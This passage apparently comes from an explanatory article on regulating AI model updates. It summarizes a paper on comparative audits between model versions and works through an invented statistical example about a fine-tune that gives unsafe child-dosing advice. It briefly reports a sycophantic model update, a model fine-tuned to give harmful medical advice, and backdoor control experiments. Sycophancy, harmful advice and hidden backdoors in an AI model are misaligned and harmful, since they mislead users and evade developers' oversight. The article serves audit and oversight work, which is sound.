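The European report must also explain how the model differs from the developer's other released models and how test scores compare across versions. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, but the developer doesn't have to pair them with an older version's responses. In California and New York, a developer could comply without mentioning the old version.

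All three rules start with the developer judging that a change is material or substantial, which can't be done accurately without some comparison of the two versions. OpenAI expected its sycophantic GPT‑4o update to be subtle, so a rule that relies on the developer's expectations might not have required a new assessment. A more reliable rule would require a quick comparison for every update, and the result would determine whether a full assessment is necessary.

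### The case for comparative explanations

Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to go further and explain each change in behavior by comparing the two versions. Their starting point is a measure $B$ of some behavior. A behavioral shift occurs at version $t$ if

$$\lVert B(M_t)-B(M_{t-1})\rVert>\varepsilon_B$$

where $M_t$ is the model and $\varepsilon_B$ is a threshold that depends on the measure and the application. In their example, three successive versions of a medical assistant tell users to seek urgent help in 80%, 90% and 20% of the cases where they should. With a threshold of 50 percentage points, only the last step is a shift.

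The choice of threshold also matters. In this example, a fall from 90% to 45% would not count, even though it would leave many people without a warning. The average would also stay the same if an update added the warning on a tenth of the prompts and removed it on another tenth, so an assessor should compare the versions prompt by prompt as well.

The paper proposes ten desiderata as guiding principles for a comparative explanation. Not every method has to meet all of them.

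| Desideratum | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | Examine both versions under the same conditions |
| Localization | Connect the change to particular parts of the model |
| Contrastive relevance | Pick out differences that go with the change in behavior |
| Robustness | Get the same explanation with reworded prompts and repeated runs |
| Specificity | Use placebo controls to rule out the general effects of training |
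| Causal verifiability | Make claims that an intervention could refute |
| Operability | Identify something that developers can act on |
| Onset localization | Find when in training the change began |
| Traceability | Record the data, prompts and settings behind each claim |
| Calibrated claims | Separate correlations from tested causes, and state the limits |

Several of these requirements also apply to methods that don't explain a model's internal computation. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested specificity with control models that had seen the trigger without learning the backdoor, and one apparent success of the weight method failed that test.

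Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate the approach with a Qwen2.5 model of half a billion weights, fine-tuned to give harmful medical advice. On 15 prompts, the two versions' activations were similar in the early layers and differed most in the third-to-last layer. When they replaced the new version's activations in that layer with the old version's, its responses became more like the old ones. They also trained a simple classifier on the activations, which identified the version that produced a response with over 95% accuracy. Shifting the activations away from the classifier's new-version side made an unsafe answer more reasonable.

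This is suggestive, but it doesn't yet meet the paper's own standards. Putting the old activations from almost any late layer into the new model might make its responses more like the old ones, so the experiment needs other layers as a control. The researchers also suggest the reverse test, putting the new activations into the old model, which should make it worse. Similarity to the old responses also only indirectly measures whether the advice is safer.

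They recommend that companies make comparative audits a condition for releasing material updates in high-stakes settings. A transition report would then summarize what changed, how certain the findings are and which failures remain. Regulators would require developers to record whether an update counts as substantial, based on how much it changes the model's purpose, performance or dangers. This would fill a gap in the three sets of rules, but developers would still be the first to judge whether an update is "material".

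The paper argues that evaluation without explanation is not enough because evaluation detects a shift only after it has happened. This is a weak objection to pre-release tests, which can detect a shift before it reaches users. A better reason to want an explanation is that it might help an assessor predict behavior on untested prompts. But if the explanation is wrong, the predictions will be too, and the assessor can find that out only by testing them on new prompts.

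### An illustration of a combined procedure

The following example shows how an assessor could use weights and outputs together. The case and all its numbers are invented.

A developer has fully assessed version A of a chat model. Version B is a fine-tune of A meant to give shorter answers. The safety case for A includes the claim that it rarely gives dangerous advice about medicines.

The assessor begins by translating the weight delta's strongest output directions into words. "Dose", "mg" and "tablet" rank near the top, but much lower in three harmless fine-tunes of A that the developer trained with the same settings. This suggests that B has learned something about medicines, but it could be harmless, such as a habit of writing "mg" instead of "milligrams".

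Next, a diffing agent sends both versions questions about medicines. After 200 prompts, it reports that B more often names a dose for a child without asking for the child's age or weight. The assessor turns this into a hypothesis that a judge can apply to a single response. The 200 prompts can't be used to test this hypothesis, because the agent chose many of them after seeing earlier responses.

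Before looking at any new data, the assessor fixes the wording of the hypothesis, the judge, the number of prompts and the decision rule. The developer may reuse the old evidence on this point only if the 95% interval rules out a rise of 2 percentage points or more. If the delta had suggested several topics, the assessor would also have to correct for testing more than one hypothesis.

For the test, the assessor takes 1,000 real questions about children's medicines that the agent has never seen. Both versions answer each question once, and the judge doesn't know which version wrote which response. Let $b$ be the number of questions where only B shows the behavior, and $c$ the number where only A does. The estimated change and its standard error are

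$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Questions on which both versions behave alike don't affect the estimated change. The table shows three possible results.

| Only B | Only A | Change in points | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | +5.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | The old evidence no longer applies |
| 45 | 30 | +1.5 | −0.2 to 3.2 | Undecided |
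| 32 | 30 | +0.2 | −1.3 to 1.7 | The developer may reuse the old evidence on this point |

The middle result is the easiest to misuse. A developer could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant difference, but the interval includes a rise of 3 points, which the decision rule doesn't allow. If the proportions stayed the same, the assessor would need about 11,500 questions to bring the upper end of the interval down to 2 points.

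If the test gives the first result, people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each version separately, since B's shorter answers may have changed how often the judge is wrong. The assessor can also remove the weight directions from B and repeat the questions to test whether those directions contribute to the behavior. If the rate falls, and removing equally large random directions has no such effect, the directions probably contribute to the behavior. If the rate doesn't fall, the finding about B's behavior still holds, but the words that led the assessor to it didn't reveal what caused the change.

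The developer now has to retrain B or add a safeguard, then test again with new questions, because it may have used the first 1,000 to design the repair. The evidence on other dangers may still carry over to B if its own assumptions hold, but the test on children's medicines can't show that they do.
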